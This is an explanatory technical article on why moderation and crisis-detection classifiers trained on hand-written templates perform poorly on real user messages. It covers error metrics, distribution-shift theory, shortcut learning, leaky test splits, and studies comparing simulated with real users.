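# Why content-moderation and crisis-detection classifiers trained on templates fail on real user messages

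## What these classifiers do and how templated training data is made

A content-moderation classifier is a program that scores a piece of text for each kind of content a service wants to catch, such as hate speech, threats or sexual material. A crisis-detection classifier does the same for signs that the writer may be thinking of suicide or self-harm. Social networks and chatbots run these programs on more text than any staff could read. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, but developers may have hardly any for the rarest and most private categories. Some developers therefore write the examples themselves using templates, which are sentence patterns with gaps for words. The resulting classifiers tend to do well on similar sentences but badly on what people type to a real service. The consequences depend on what the service does with the scores.

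The simplest input is a single text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation classifier, which returns eight scores: one each for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three more for the most severe forms of sexual content, hate and violence. Other systems take in more than one message. Anthropic's post on user well-being describes a small model that scans whole conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, as they happen. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a separate model writes notes on conversations that bear on a serious safety concern, and that ChatGPT can draw on these notes in later conversations.

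Whether a detection is correct depends partly on policy. Anthropic's written protocol covers people who ask how to help a friend in distress, as well as fiction that centres on suicide. Flagging a novelist's draft scene about suicide is therefore correct on Claude.ai, but could be a false alarm on a service meant to find only people at risk.

### What a flag sets off, and what mistakes cost

On Claude.ai, a flag brings up a dismissible banner with helplines. Other responses have more serious consequences. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that block replies that go against ChatGPT's safety training. It also describes a small team that reviews conversations about plans to harm others, can ban accounts, and may refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a later scheme that lets adults nominate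 a friend or relative. If automated monitoring detects a serious self-harm concern, trained reviewers look at the case and decide whether to notify that person.

When a crisis-detection classifier misses a message, someone at risk sees no banner with crisis resources, though the chatbot may still point them to help. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of the mental-health chatbot Ash, therefore counts an end-to-end failure only when neither the banner nor the chatbot's reply gave crisis resources. In moderation, a miss lets harmful text through. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that this had happened in ChatGPT, usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe the content was.

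The harm from a false alarm varies more. A needless banner briefly irritates the user. A needless notice to a trusted contact can frighten a friend, and even if the case stops with the reviewers, strangers have seen a private conversation. In moderation, false alarms can harm the people the system is meant to protect. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) points out that a classifier that flags reclaimed slurs penalises the communities those slurs target, and that one that flags replies to hate speech undermines the people arguing against it.

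### Measuring misses and false alarms

Suppose a service receives 1,000 messages, 20 of them from people in crisis. The prevalence, or the share of messages that truly belong to the class, is then 2%. The classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the service flags those above a chosen threshold. The table shows invented figures for one classifier at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Crisis messages flagged (of 20) | Harmless messages flagged (of 980) | Sensitivity | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
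|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 0.5% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 49 | 80% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 19 | 196 | 95% | 5% | 20% | 9% |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of crisis messages that the classifier flags. In the middle row, it is 16 of 20, or 80%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the other 20%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Clinical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which here is 95%. Precision, which clinical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged messages that are crisis messages, here 16 of 65, or about 25%.

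A classifier can have a low false-alarm rate and still have low precision. In the middle row, only one harmless message in twenty is flagged, but three flags in four are wrong because harmless messages outnumber crisis messages by 49 to 1. Precision also changes with the traffic. If only 10 in 1,000 messages were crisis messages, the same classifier's precision would fall to about 14%, with no change in its sensitivity or false-alarm rate. Plain accuracy is close to useless when crisis messages are this rare, because even at the 49-to-1 ratio a program that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time.

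The right threshold for a classifier depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Lowering it catches more people in crisis but also bothers more people who are not. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) accepts some false alarms to get useful recall. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* prefers offering help that nobody needed to missing someone who could have used it, which makes sense for a banner that a user can close. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach for a Google DeepMind detector of requests to help with cyberattacks. It sets thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for ordinary traffic. Requests for help defending a computer system are common and look very much like requests for help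 attacking one.

To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity at every possible threshold. AUPRC is 1 for a classifier that ranks every crisis message above every harmless one, and roughly equal to the prevalence, 0.02 in the example, for one that assigns scores at random. A middling AUPRC on a rare class can therefore reflect considerable skill. Markov and colleagues report 0.807 for self-harm on a test set that contains no traffic from OpenAI's own services.

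### The forms in use today

The fine-tuned text classifier is the most familiar design. Developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on labelled examples until it gives usable category scores. Markov and colleagues took a small GPT model and replaced its final layer, which predicts the next word, with eight small networks, one for each category.

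A language model can also serve as a judge without further training. The developer writes instructions, appends the message and takes the verdict from the model's answer. Some developers train a model for the job. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) names LlamaGuard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma among these "guardrail" models, compact language models fine-tuned on fixed lists of harms. A judge of this kind works on a wide range of text, but running one over every conversation is expensive. Kramár and colleagues note that it could double the cost of a service if the judge were as capable as the model it monitors.

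An activation probe avoids most of that expense. While a chatbot processes a message it computes long lists of numbers, its internal states, for every token (a word or a piece of one). A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input in place of the text. In the simplest version, the linear probe, the score is

(1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ

where *x*ⱼ is the internal state at token *j*, *n* is the number of tokens, and *w* is a set of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples. The chatbot has to compute the internal states anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill. The best probes that Kramár and colleagues built had error rates comparable to those of a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also tried a cascade with two thresholds: the probe alone decided the cases with very low or very high scores, and the language model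 judged those in between. Passing on about 8% of cases gave fewer errors than either method managed alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into versions of Gemini that the public uses. These results do not bear on templates directly, because the harmless examples in the study included real user traffic with personal details removed.

A fine-tuned classifier or a probe learns its whole task from labelled examples. A prompted judge can start without any, but its developers still need labelled messages to choose between prompts and measure how often the judge is wrong. Templated data can therefore distort the training of a classifier or a probe, and it can make test results misleading for all three.

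### Filling a template

A template is a sentence pattern with slots. Here is a harmless one:

"I want to [ACTION] [TIME]."

In the pattern "I want to [ACTION] [TIME]", the list for [ACTION] might hold *bake bread*, *call my sister*, *plant tomatoes* and *practise the piano*, and the list for [TIME] *tonight*, *tomorrow* and *this weekend*. A short script combines every action with every time to produce 4 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I want to bake bread tonight" to "I want to practise the piano this weekend". Adding five entries to each list raises the count to 9 × 8 = 72, and fifty such patterns would give 3,600 examples for perhaps a day's work. The developer labels each pattern or word list once, and every sentence made from it gets that label. For a crisis classifier, the developer would fill [ACTION] from one list of dangerous acts and one of ordinary ones, producing both classes from a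 single pattern. Longer lists quickly multiply the examples, but the number of sentence structures is still limited to the number of patterns written by hand.

Companies use this method for training. An early version of OpenAI's classifier rated the phrase "black women" alone as hateful. Markov and colleagues responded with templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which produced a hateful example when the subject was a demographic group and a safe one when it was an object, such as "black blanket".

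Text generated by a language model differs from a filled-in template, even when the prompt is itself a template. To get their first self-harm examples, Markov and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with slots for the narrator, the time of the event, the type of text, a word that had to appear and the standard of writing. The slots were only in the instructions, so the model was free to choose the wording of each example. This makes the examples more varied but their labels somewhat less certain, because a model asked for a borderline case may write one that doesn't fit the intended label. Mazza and Levi's method has a panel of language-model judges check each generated example, and discards those where the panel cannot agree with the intended label. "Simulated message" is the broader term for anything that a language model, or a developer imagining a user, writes in place of a real person.

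People write social-media posts, such as the tweets many hate-speech classifiers learn from, for their own reasons. But they are addressing followers or a forum, and a labeller who has never met them later decides what they meant. For a deployed classifier, a real message is one that a person sent to the service using it for their own purposes, so a scraped post is only a stand-in. Results for one kind of text do not automatically apply to another. Most published studies use generated or scraped text, so applying their results to hand-written templates requires an argument each time.

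### Why developers start there

Before launch, a service has no traffic to learn from. After launch, examples of the content a classifier must detect are scarce (Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts) and are among the most private things people write. OpenAI masked personal details before training on its traffic, and could not release the test set it drew from that traffic for privacy and legal reasons. Labelling also costs money. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a paper from JPMorgan Chase, gives the lack of positive examples and the expense of human annotation as reasons for generating data, and Mazza and Levi of Plurai make much the same case. Both papers concern text generated by language models, but these reasons apply equally to templates, which cost even less.

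The advantage of templates over the alternatives is control. A developer can produce equal numbers of examples for every group, or pairs of sentences that differ in one word and carry opposite labels. Developers can't collect such pairs on demand from real traffic. This control is very useful for testing, and the best-known templated dataset in content moderation is a test set.

### HateCheck

HateCheck is a suite of functional tests for English hate-speech classifiers. Each functional test is a set of short cases that checks one capability, such as recognising that "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" is not hateful. Röttger and colleagues listed 59 candidate capabilities based on earlier research and interviews with 21 staff of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29 for which they could write short, self-contained cases with a clear label. Eighteen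 cover forms of hate, including threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven cover harmless text that resembles hate. Each harmless case is a small alteration of a hateful one, such as "I hate immigrants" changed to "I love immigrants".

The team wrote 460 templates with slots for a group or a slur, which yielded 3,495 cases, and wrote another 406 cases individually, for a total of 3,901. The average case is just under nine words long. Five trained annotators labelled each case, and their agreement was nearly perfect (0.93 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement). The team dropped the 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. It also dropped every other case from the same templates, so that no group would have fewer cases than the rest, leaving 3,728 cases.

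The fixed patterns make some faults easy to see. Each of seven groups appears in the same 421 sentences, with only the group's name changed. One classifier, fine-tuned by the team on about 25,000 labelled tweets, got 35% of these sentences right for women and between 69% and 74% for each of the other groups. This gap would be hard to isolate with an ordinary test set, because each group attracts different insults from different people.

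Röttger and colleagues intend HateCheck as an evaluation tool to complement tests on real hate speech, not to replace them. They note that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. They say extra training examples could be modelled on the tests a classifier fails, but warn that these could introduce new biases. Markov and colleagues likewise judged hand-crafted data "more suitable for evaluation" because there is so little of it, although OpenAI's own training data included HateCheck sentences.

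## Why a classifier trained on templates learns the templates

Training adjusts a classifier until its scores match the labels on its training examples. Good results carry over to real messages only if those messages resemble the examples in the features the classifier relies on. When the examples are hand-written templates, that resemblance is unlikely.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between a classifier's training examples and the messages it receives in use. Here *x* is a message and *y* is its correct label. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which probabilities change and which stay fixed. The examples in the last column are invented.

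| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example with templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which messages arrive, p(*x*) | The correct label for a given message, p(*y* given *x*) | Templates run to about nine words; users type two words or two pages |
| Label shift | How common each class is, p(*y*) | What the messages in each class look like, p(*x* given *y*) | Half the templates are crisis messages, against 2% of traffic |
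| Concept shift | The correct label for a given message, p(*y* given *x*) | Which messages arrive, p(*x*) | "I want to end it tonight" counts as a crisis in the templates but usually refers to a relationship in the traffic |

These categories are less distinct in practice. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the literature often doesn't specify what happens to the remaining probabilities when one changes. If crisis messages become more common, for example, the overall mix of messages changes too. Templated data can introduce all three shifts at once, and a developer can do much more about some than others.

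A change in class frequency is the easiest kind of shift to correct. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the standard method, which uses Bayes' theorem to replace the old class frequencies with the new ones. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of crisis and harmless templates gives a message a crisis probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If 2% of real messages are crisis messages, the starting odds are 2 to 98 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18, a probability of about 16%. This correction assumes that real crisis messages look like the crisis templates, which may not be true.

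When inputs change between training and use, the usual remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the real traffic. This requires overlap, meaning that any message that can appear in use must have had some chance of appearing in training. A script that fills fifty patterns can produce only 3,600 sentences, and weighting cannot make up for a kind of message that has no examples. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) uses a worked example to show that adaptation is impossible without overlap or some further assumption.

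A change in what the label means is harder still, because the relation between messages and labels has changed in an unknown way. Templates introduce this change through how they are labelled. A developer who lists "end it" as a dangerous act labels every sentence containing it a crisis, while someone reviewing real traffic would look at the rest of the conversation first. Measuring how often their labels disagree requires labelled real messages.

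### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do when the data changes. Let *H* be the set of classifiers that a training procedure could produce, and *h* any one of them. With templates as the training data, the limit is

error of *h* in use ≤ error of *h* on templates + ½*d* + *λ*

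Error here is the share of messages that *h* labels wrongly. Training pushes the error on templates close to zero, so the bound's usefulness depends on the other two terms.

The divergence *d* measures how differently the classifiers in *H* behave on templates and real messages. Any two of them disagree on some share of the templates and some share of the real messages, and *d* is twice the largest gap between those shares for any pair. For example, one classifier in *H* might classify a sentence by its opening words and another by its meaning. If they agree on every template but disagree on 40% of real messages, ½*d* is at least 0.4.

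*λ* is the combined error of the best joint classifier, the one in *H* with the smallest sum of errors on templates and on real messages. If *λ* is large, no classifier in *H* does well on both, perhaps because the labels mean different things, and training on templates alone is unlikely to produce a classifier that works on real messages.

The proof uses the best joint classifier, *g*. On real messages, *h*'s error rate is at most *g*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of *d*, their disagreement rate on real messages is at most ½*d* higher than on templates. On templates, their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where *λ* is the sum of *g*'s error rates on real messages and on templates.

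A developer can estimate *d* without any crisis labels by training a second classifier to tell templates from real messages. ½*d* is roughly 1 minus the sum of that classifier's two error rates. If it mistakes 5% of templates for real messages and 5% of real messages for templates, ½*d* is about 0.9. Templates are probably about this easy to spot, because they have uniform length and repeated wording. If the crisis classifier has an error of 1% on templates and *λ* is 3%, the upper bound on its error on real messages is then about 94%.

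A bound of 94% means only that good results on templates guarantee almost nothing, not that 94% of labels will be wrong. The second classifier may be using differences such as capital letters, which might not affect the crisis score.

The bound is also hard to compute. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, point out that nobody can estimate *λ* without labelled examples from the target domain, here the real traffic. For neural networks, finding the true *d* would mean searching over every pair of classifiers, and a partial search gives too low a figure. The full theorem also adds a term for estimating *d* from a finite sample:

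4 √[(2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/*δ*)) / *m*]

Here *m* is the number of texts from each side, *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and *v* is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that classifiers in *H* can label in every possible way. For a linear rule, *v* is one more than the number of inputs (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020, *A survey on domain adaptation theory*), so a linear probe on 1,000 numbers has a *v* of 1,001. With 10,000 texts from each side and a *δ* of 0.05, this term alone is about 5.6, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 60 million texts from each side.

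Breitholtz and Johansson computed four bounds of this general type for two image tasks, one with handwritten digits and one with X-rays. All four were above 1, too high to be informative. Some became informative when they used part of the training data to set the starting point of the calculation. They tested images rather than text, but they chose conditions that favoured the bounds, including overlap, which templates lack.

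The bound is also weak for crisis detection because it covers the error over all messages. If only 2% of messages come from people in crisis, a classifier could miss every one of those people and still meet a guarantee of at most 3% error.

Training the classifier until its internal features look the same for templates and real messages can shrink *d*, which causes much of the trouble, but the classifier may still fail in use. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs a case where this happens even though the training error is small. It also proves that matching the features makes errors unavoidable when class frequencies differ between templates and real messages. If the features have the same distribution for both, the classifier must flag the same share of each. A classifier that is perfect on templates, half of them crisis messages, would then flag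 half of all real messages. If 2% of real messages were crisis messages, at least 48% of the classifier's labels on real messages would be wrong.

Training on labelled real messages is a surer solution. Ben-David and colleagues analysed training on a mixture of template and real examples, and found that *d* and *λ* matter less as the real examples get more weight. In Redko and colleagues' account of that result, the template data starts to do harm once there are about *v*/*A*² labelled real examples, where *A* is the total divergence between the domains. With the linear probe above and an *A* of 0.93 (0.9 for ½*d* and 0.03 for *λ*, ignoring the sampling term), that is roughly 1,200 real messages. This is only a rough guide because it comes from minimising a loose bound. A random sample of that size would contain about 24 crisis messages.

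### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions, such as real use. Such a rule relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. Templates contain many such features because the person writing a template already has its label in mind.

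Suppose a developer writes 20 crisis templates and 20 harmless ones, then fills in each one 25 times to make 1,000 sentences. Nineteen of the crisis templates happen to begin with "I want to", and only one of the harmless ones does. A rule that flags every sentence with that opening is right for 38 of the 40 templates, or 95% of the sentences.

A rule that gets the meaning of every sentence right would still disagree with some labels, because the developer labelled whole patterns, and two of the 25 fillings in each pattern give a sentence that doesn't fit the label. For example, a pattern written for "I want to end my life" might also produce "I want to end my phone contract". The rule therefore matches the labels only 92% of the time and makes 80 errors in training, compared with 50 for a rule that uses the opening words. A training procedure that minimises errors will favour the opening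 words.

The order reverses in use. Suppose 3 of the 20 crisis messages in a service's traffic begin with "I want to", as do 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The opening-words rule then catches 15% of the crisis messages, and only 3 of its 52 flags are correct.

Correcting the labels would not be enough. If every crisis pattern had the opening and no harmless one did, both rules would fit perfectly labelled data equally well. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) analyses a similar example, in which two features each classify the training domain perfectly but only one works in the target domain. With a single training domain and no target labels, a developer cannot tell which one. A developer can remove the clue in the opening words by filling the same pattern from both a dangerous list and an ordinary one, as Markov and colleagues did with their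 "[subject] is selfish" templates. They think the contrast pushed the classifier to use combinations of words rather than single words, but a classifier can still memorise a short word list.

Filling the same templates more times makes the bias easier to learn. *Competency Problems* (2021) assumes that, in a language task, no single word should predict the label. It shows that if there is any bias in how people write the examples, statistically significant links between single words and labels become more likely as the dataset grows. For example, if half of all sentences in a dataset are crisis sentences, but 55% of those containing "tonight" are, the excess over 100 "tonight" sentences is one standard error, which could easily be chance. Over 10,000 it is ten standard errors, and a script can generate that many sentences from the same templates.

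Markov and colleagues found that OpenAI's classifier could flag the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate because it had learned a shortcut from HateCheck sentences. All 21 training examples containing the phrase came from HateCheck, and 17 of them were hateful. The classifier also gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its hateful examples were short tweets from academic datasets.

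In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned BERT, a small pretrained language model, on tweets and then on HateCheck, which seems to have taught it a stranger shortcut. One harmless tweet asked for a scholarship, with a space after almost every letter. The model gave it a 98% probability of being harmless before the HateCheck training and 1% afterwards. HateCheck's deliberate misspellings appear among its hateful cases, so the model had probably learned to treat spaced-out letters as a sign of hate.

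However, a classifier does not always rely mainly on shortcuts. To see which words their classifier depended on, Markov and colleagues removed tokens from each training example until its score fell below 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16, and about 97% of what remained was unsafe language. Their training data included real traffic and scraped text as well as templates, so a classifier trained on templates alone might do worse.

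### Why a random test split hides the problem

Developers usually test a classifier on examples held out of training. With templates, this test can be almost worthless, because the held-out sentences come from templates the classifier was also trained on. The same 1,000 sentences come from 40 templates with 25 fillings each. A random split of 80% for training and 20% for testing puts, on average, 20 sentences from each template in the training set and 5 in the test set. A template is new to the classifier only if all 25 of its sentences land in the test set, and the chance of that is 0.2²⁵, or about 3 in a billion billion.

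The test therefore measures how well the classifier handles templates it has already learned when their slots are filled with new words. The opening-words rule would score about 95% on it, as it did in training.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. If a classifier tends to get all the fillings of a template right or all of them wrong, 25 sentences tell the developer little more than one. Survey statisticians have a formula for this:

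effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of sentences, *k* the number per template, and *r* the correlation between results for sentences from the same template. With an *r* of 1, the 1,000 sentences are equivalent to 40 independent ones. With an *r* of 0.5 they are equivalent to 77, and with an *r* of 0.1, to 294. The formula doesn't account for one developer having imagined all the sentences.

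Luz de Araujo and Roth's results with HateCheck fit this account. When they split its cases at random, with half going to training, accuracy on the held-out cases rose sharply. Under that split, a template with seven fillings, one for each identity group, had less than a 1% chance (0.5⁷) of being wholly absent from training. When they instead held out particular kinds of case, performance carried over quite well to new identity groups, since these appear in the same templates as the others, but less well to new functional tests, which have their own templates. When they held out whole families of tests, such as every case involving negation, accuracy was slightly lower than without any HateCheck training, though the drop was not statistically significant. Template-disjoint splits, which keep all the sentences from a template on one side, would expose much of this weakness before release.

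### What goes wrong with each kind of message

Misspellings change how text is split into tokens before the classifier processes it. Language models use a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and a common word usually has its own. "Suicide" might be a single token, while "suiceide" might become "su", "ice" and "ide". A classifier trained on correctly spelled templates has learned what the whole word implies, but the pieces are weaker evidence of that meaning, and some, like "ice", have unrelated associations. When Markov and colleagues applied their token-removal test to an insult typed with spaces between its letters, the classifier's score depended on only the last two letters.

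Very short messages fail for a different reason. They may contain only the shortcut word, as "all immigrants." did, with none of the other words that can outweigh it in a full sentence. If "tonight" is a shortcut for crisis, a user who answers a question about dinner with "not tonight" may get a helpline banner. Someone who types "cant anymore" may not get one, because neither word is on the developer's list.

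A message in another language shares almost no features with English templates beyond names, numbers and borrowed words. A classifier that relies on English words finds almost no evidence in it either way, so it gives the message about the same score as empty text. In a message that mixes languages, it scores only the English part, and the part that matters may be in the other language. The *d* in the bound is close to its maximum because Spanish messages are trivial to tell from English templates. About 5% of OpenAI's training examples were not in English, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested the classifier on non-English text.

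With long messages, the trouble comes from how a classifier combines evidence. The linear probe described earlier averages a score over all the tokens. Suppose ten tokens of a 1,000-token message express suicidal intent and score +4 each, while the other 990 score −1. The average is

(10 × 4 − 990 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.95

The usual conversion turns this into a probability of 28%. Sent alone, the same ten tokens would average +4, or 98%. With a threshold of 50%, 40 ordinary tokens, or about two sentences of small talk, are enough to cancel them out.

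An attention probe reduces this dilution by using a weighted average, in which each token's weight is *e* raised to a learned relevance score. In the example, the ten tokens outweigh the other 990 if their relevance scores are at least 3.2 higher. With 100,000 other tokens, their scores must be at least 7.8 higher. Templates do not train the probe for either case, because they contain so little irrelevant text.

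Taking the maximum avoids dilution altogether. Kramár and colleagues designed a probe called MultiMax, which uses the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scores, so that harmful content keeps its full weight however much text surrounds it. The price is more false alarms. Suppose a classifier scores a text in windows of ten tokens, flags the text if any window exceeds the threshold, and has a false-alarm chance of 0.0001 per window. For a harmless text of 10,000 windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is

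1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each window has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, a text of 100 windows has about a 1% chance of at least one. This assumes the windows are independent. Passages in the same text tend to resemble each other, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it would still grow with length. Keeping it to 1% over 10,000 windows would require raising the threshold until the false-alarm chance per window was about one in a million, and the classifier would then miss more of the short crisis messages. Kramár and colleagues measured both false alarms and missed detections on very long prompts.

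A developer who has only templates would not foresee either problem. In a nine-word sentence, the average and the maximum rarely lead to different decisions, so tests on templates give little reason to choose between them. Such tests also can't detect a false-alarm chance of 0.0001, because 500 harmless templates would produce only 0.05 false alarms on average.

Sometimes no single message contains the disclosure. Over an evening, a user might mention that her sister has taken the dog, that she has paid off her last bills, and that she won't need the flat after Friday. Suppose each remark is four times as likely from someone in crisis as from anyone else. Starting from a prevalence of 2%, any one of them raises the probability of crisis to about 8%. If they are independent, all three together multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability to 57%. A classifier that scores each message separately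 gives none of them more than about 8%, so taking the highest score in the conversation doesn't help. When every template contains a complete disclosure, the training data has no examples of evidence accumulating across messages.

### What large pretrained models might change

Developers now build classifiers on large pretrained models, so the classifier no longer has to learn the language from the templates, although much of the argument above assumes that it does. A pretrained model has already processed huge amounts of misspelled, informal and multilingual text. Its internal states for "suiceide" may be close to its states for "suicide", and its states for a Spanish sentence may be close to its states for the English translation. A classifier built on these states might need only a few templates to learn which meaning to detect. Kramár and colleagues describe large language models as inherently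 more robust to distribution shift because of their generality.

This argument is plausible for misspellings and other languages. If it is right, the gap between templates and real messages should narrow as the underlying model grows, and a prompted judge should have the smallest gap because it was never trained on the templates.

The argument is weaker for shortcuts. The internal states of a large model represent a sentence's opening words as well as its meaning, and if both predict the label in the templates, a classifier can learn to use either. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for detecting malicious requests from a language model's internal states relied mainly on typical phrasing and trigger words. The probes did poorly at separating malicious from harmless requests once the researchers controlled for these patterns. The requests came from published benchmarks rather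 than slot-filling templates, but benchmarks also contain recurring phrasing that a probe can learn.

The failures caused by dilution and scattered disclosures depend on how the classifier combines scores and how much of the conversation it receives, so a better underlying model would not fix them unless the developer also changed the design. A prompted judge that receives the whole conversation could in principle avoid both.

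Researchers could separate these possibilities by training classifiers on the same templates, using underlying models of several sizes, and testing them on misspelled messages, messages in other languages, and correctly spelled English messages that lack the templates' usual openings. If the performance gap on all three shrinks as the models get larger, pretraining makes up for the templates. If it shrinks only on the first two, the classifiers still rely on the shortcuts.

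## How real messages differ from templated and simulated ones

Researchers have compared real and artificial messages by counting words, errors and polite phrases in each. The artificial messages are nearly always simulated rather than templated, because most of these researchers wanted to know whether a language model could serve as a user simulator, standing in for people when developers test a chatbot. The studies did not test classifiers, so they show how the texts differ but not how those differences would affect a classifier.

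### Customers and simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, using the same automated agent. Only 1.0% of the turns GPT-4o wrote as a customer were three words or shorter, compared with 29.0% of human turns. Politeness markers such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry" appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 15.3% of human turns.

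In one task, a customer was returning an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The human participant playing the customer typed a name and five digits. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, opened with "Sure!", put each detail in a full sentence and added that it unfortunately couldn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, while the human took eight.

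GPT-4o is an old model and was one of the weaker imitators of style. The study scores each simulator's style from 0 to 100 by comparing eight rates with the human rates. Each rate's score is twice the smaller value divided by the sum of the two values, so GPT-4o gets 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0), or about 7 out of 100, for its short turns. Its average over all eight rates was 31.5. Qwen3-235B, a larger open model, averaged 60.8, and comparing one group of human participants with another gave 87.4.

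Asking for more realism improved only some measures. On 50 tasks, the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11% on those tasks. But turns containing a long dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people, and expressions of uncertainty rose from about the human rate to double that rate. A developer who asks a language model for "realistic" crisis messages may get similarly mixed results.

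The human turns in this study were written by paid recruits playing a customer from written instructions, so they are not real messages in the sense used here. Somebody whose own parcel has gone missing might be blunter. The recruits were also mostly English speakers in the United States. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar retail tasks, and again found that simulated users were more polite and asked more questions. The agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with people by 11.7 percentage points on average for American speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates are only an indirect sign of how people write, but the gap suggests that simulated users resemble some groups less than others.

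### Evidence from chat logs

Logs of ordinary chatbot use avoid the problem of role-play. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of people's chats with language models. They summarised the task in each conversation, gave the summary to a simulator, and had it discuss the task with a chatbot. Some simulators had only a generic instruction to act as a human user, while others had a persona that fitted the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes.

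| Who wrote the user's side | Words per conversation | Reading grade | Vocabulary diversity | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 11.4 | 59 | 9.2 |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.1 | 21 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 6.8 | 112 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, persona | 524 | 7.7 | 117 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 9.3 | 153 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2, persona | 2,102 | 12.1 | 130 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 6.4 | 113 | 2.0 |
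| Gemma 3, persona | 412 | 7.4 | 120 | 2.0 |

All six prompted simulators wrote at least twice as much as real users and used a more varied vocabulary. Most were also easier to read and made fewer errors, as counted by an automatic grammar checker. GPT-5.2 was the exception, making slightly more errors than real users when given the generic instruction and writing less readable messages than they did when given a persona. The reading grade rises with the number of words per sentence, so leaving out full stops can make a user's writing seem harder to read, and the simulators' better readability may partly reflect better punctuation.

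UserLM, a small model trained on WildChat to write as users do, came closer to the real error rate but wrote too little, partly because of its settings. Liu and colleagues followed its developers' advice and had it rewrite any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, which ruled out one-word replies and two-page accounts even if it had learned to write them from the logs.

The length of real users' messages also varied by subject, a pattern the simulators hardly reproduced. Across the 16 subjects in the sample, the correlation between real and simulated word counts was about zero for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 with the generic instruction, and 0.42 for UserLM. These correlations are rough because they are based on only 16 points.

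For crisis detection, the difference in what people disclose may matter more than the other differences. The simulated users mentioned their relationships, past and plans more often than real users did, so a classifier trained on their messages gets context that a real person often leaves out. However, only 62 of the conversations were about mental health, and the sample is a poor guide to moderation because the team used the part of WildChat with toxic conversations removed. The team also kept only English conversations that stayed on one task for at least four turns.

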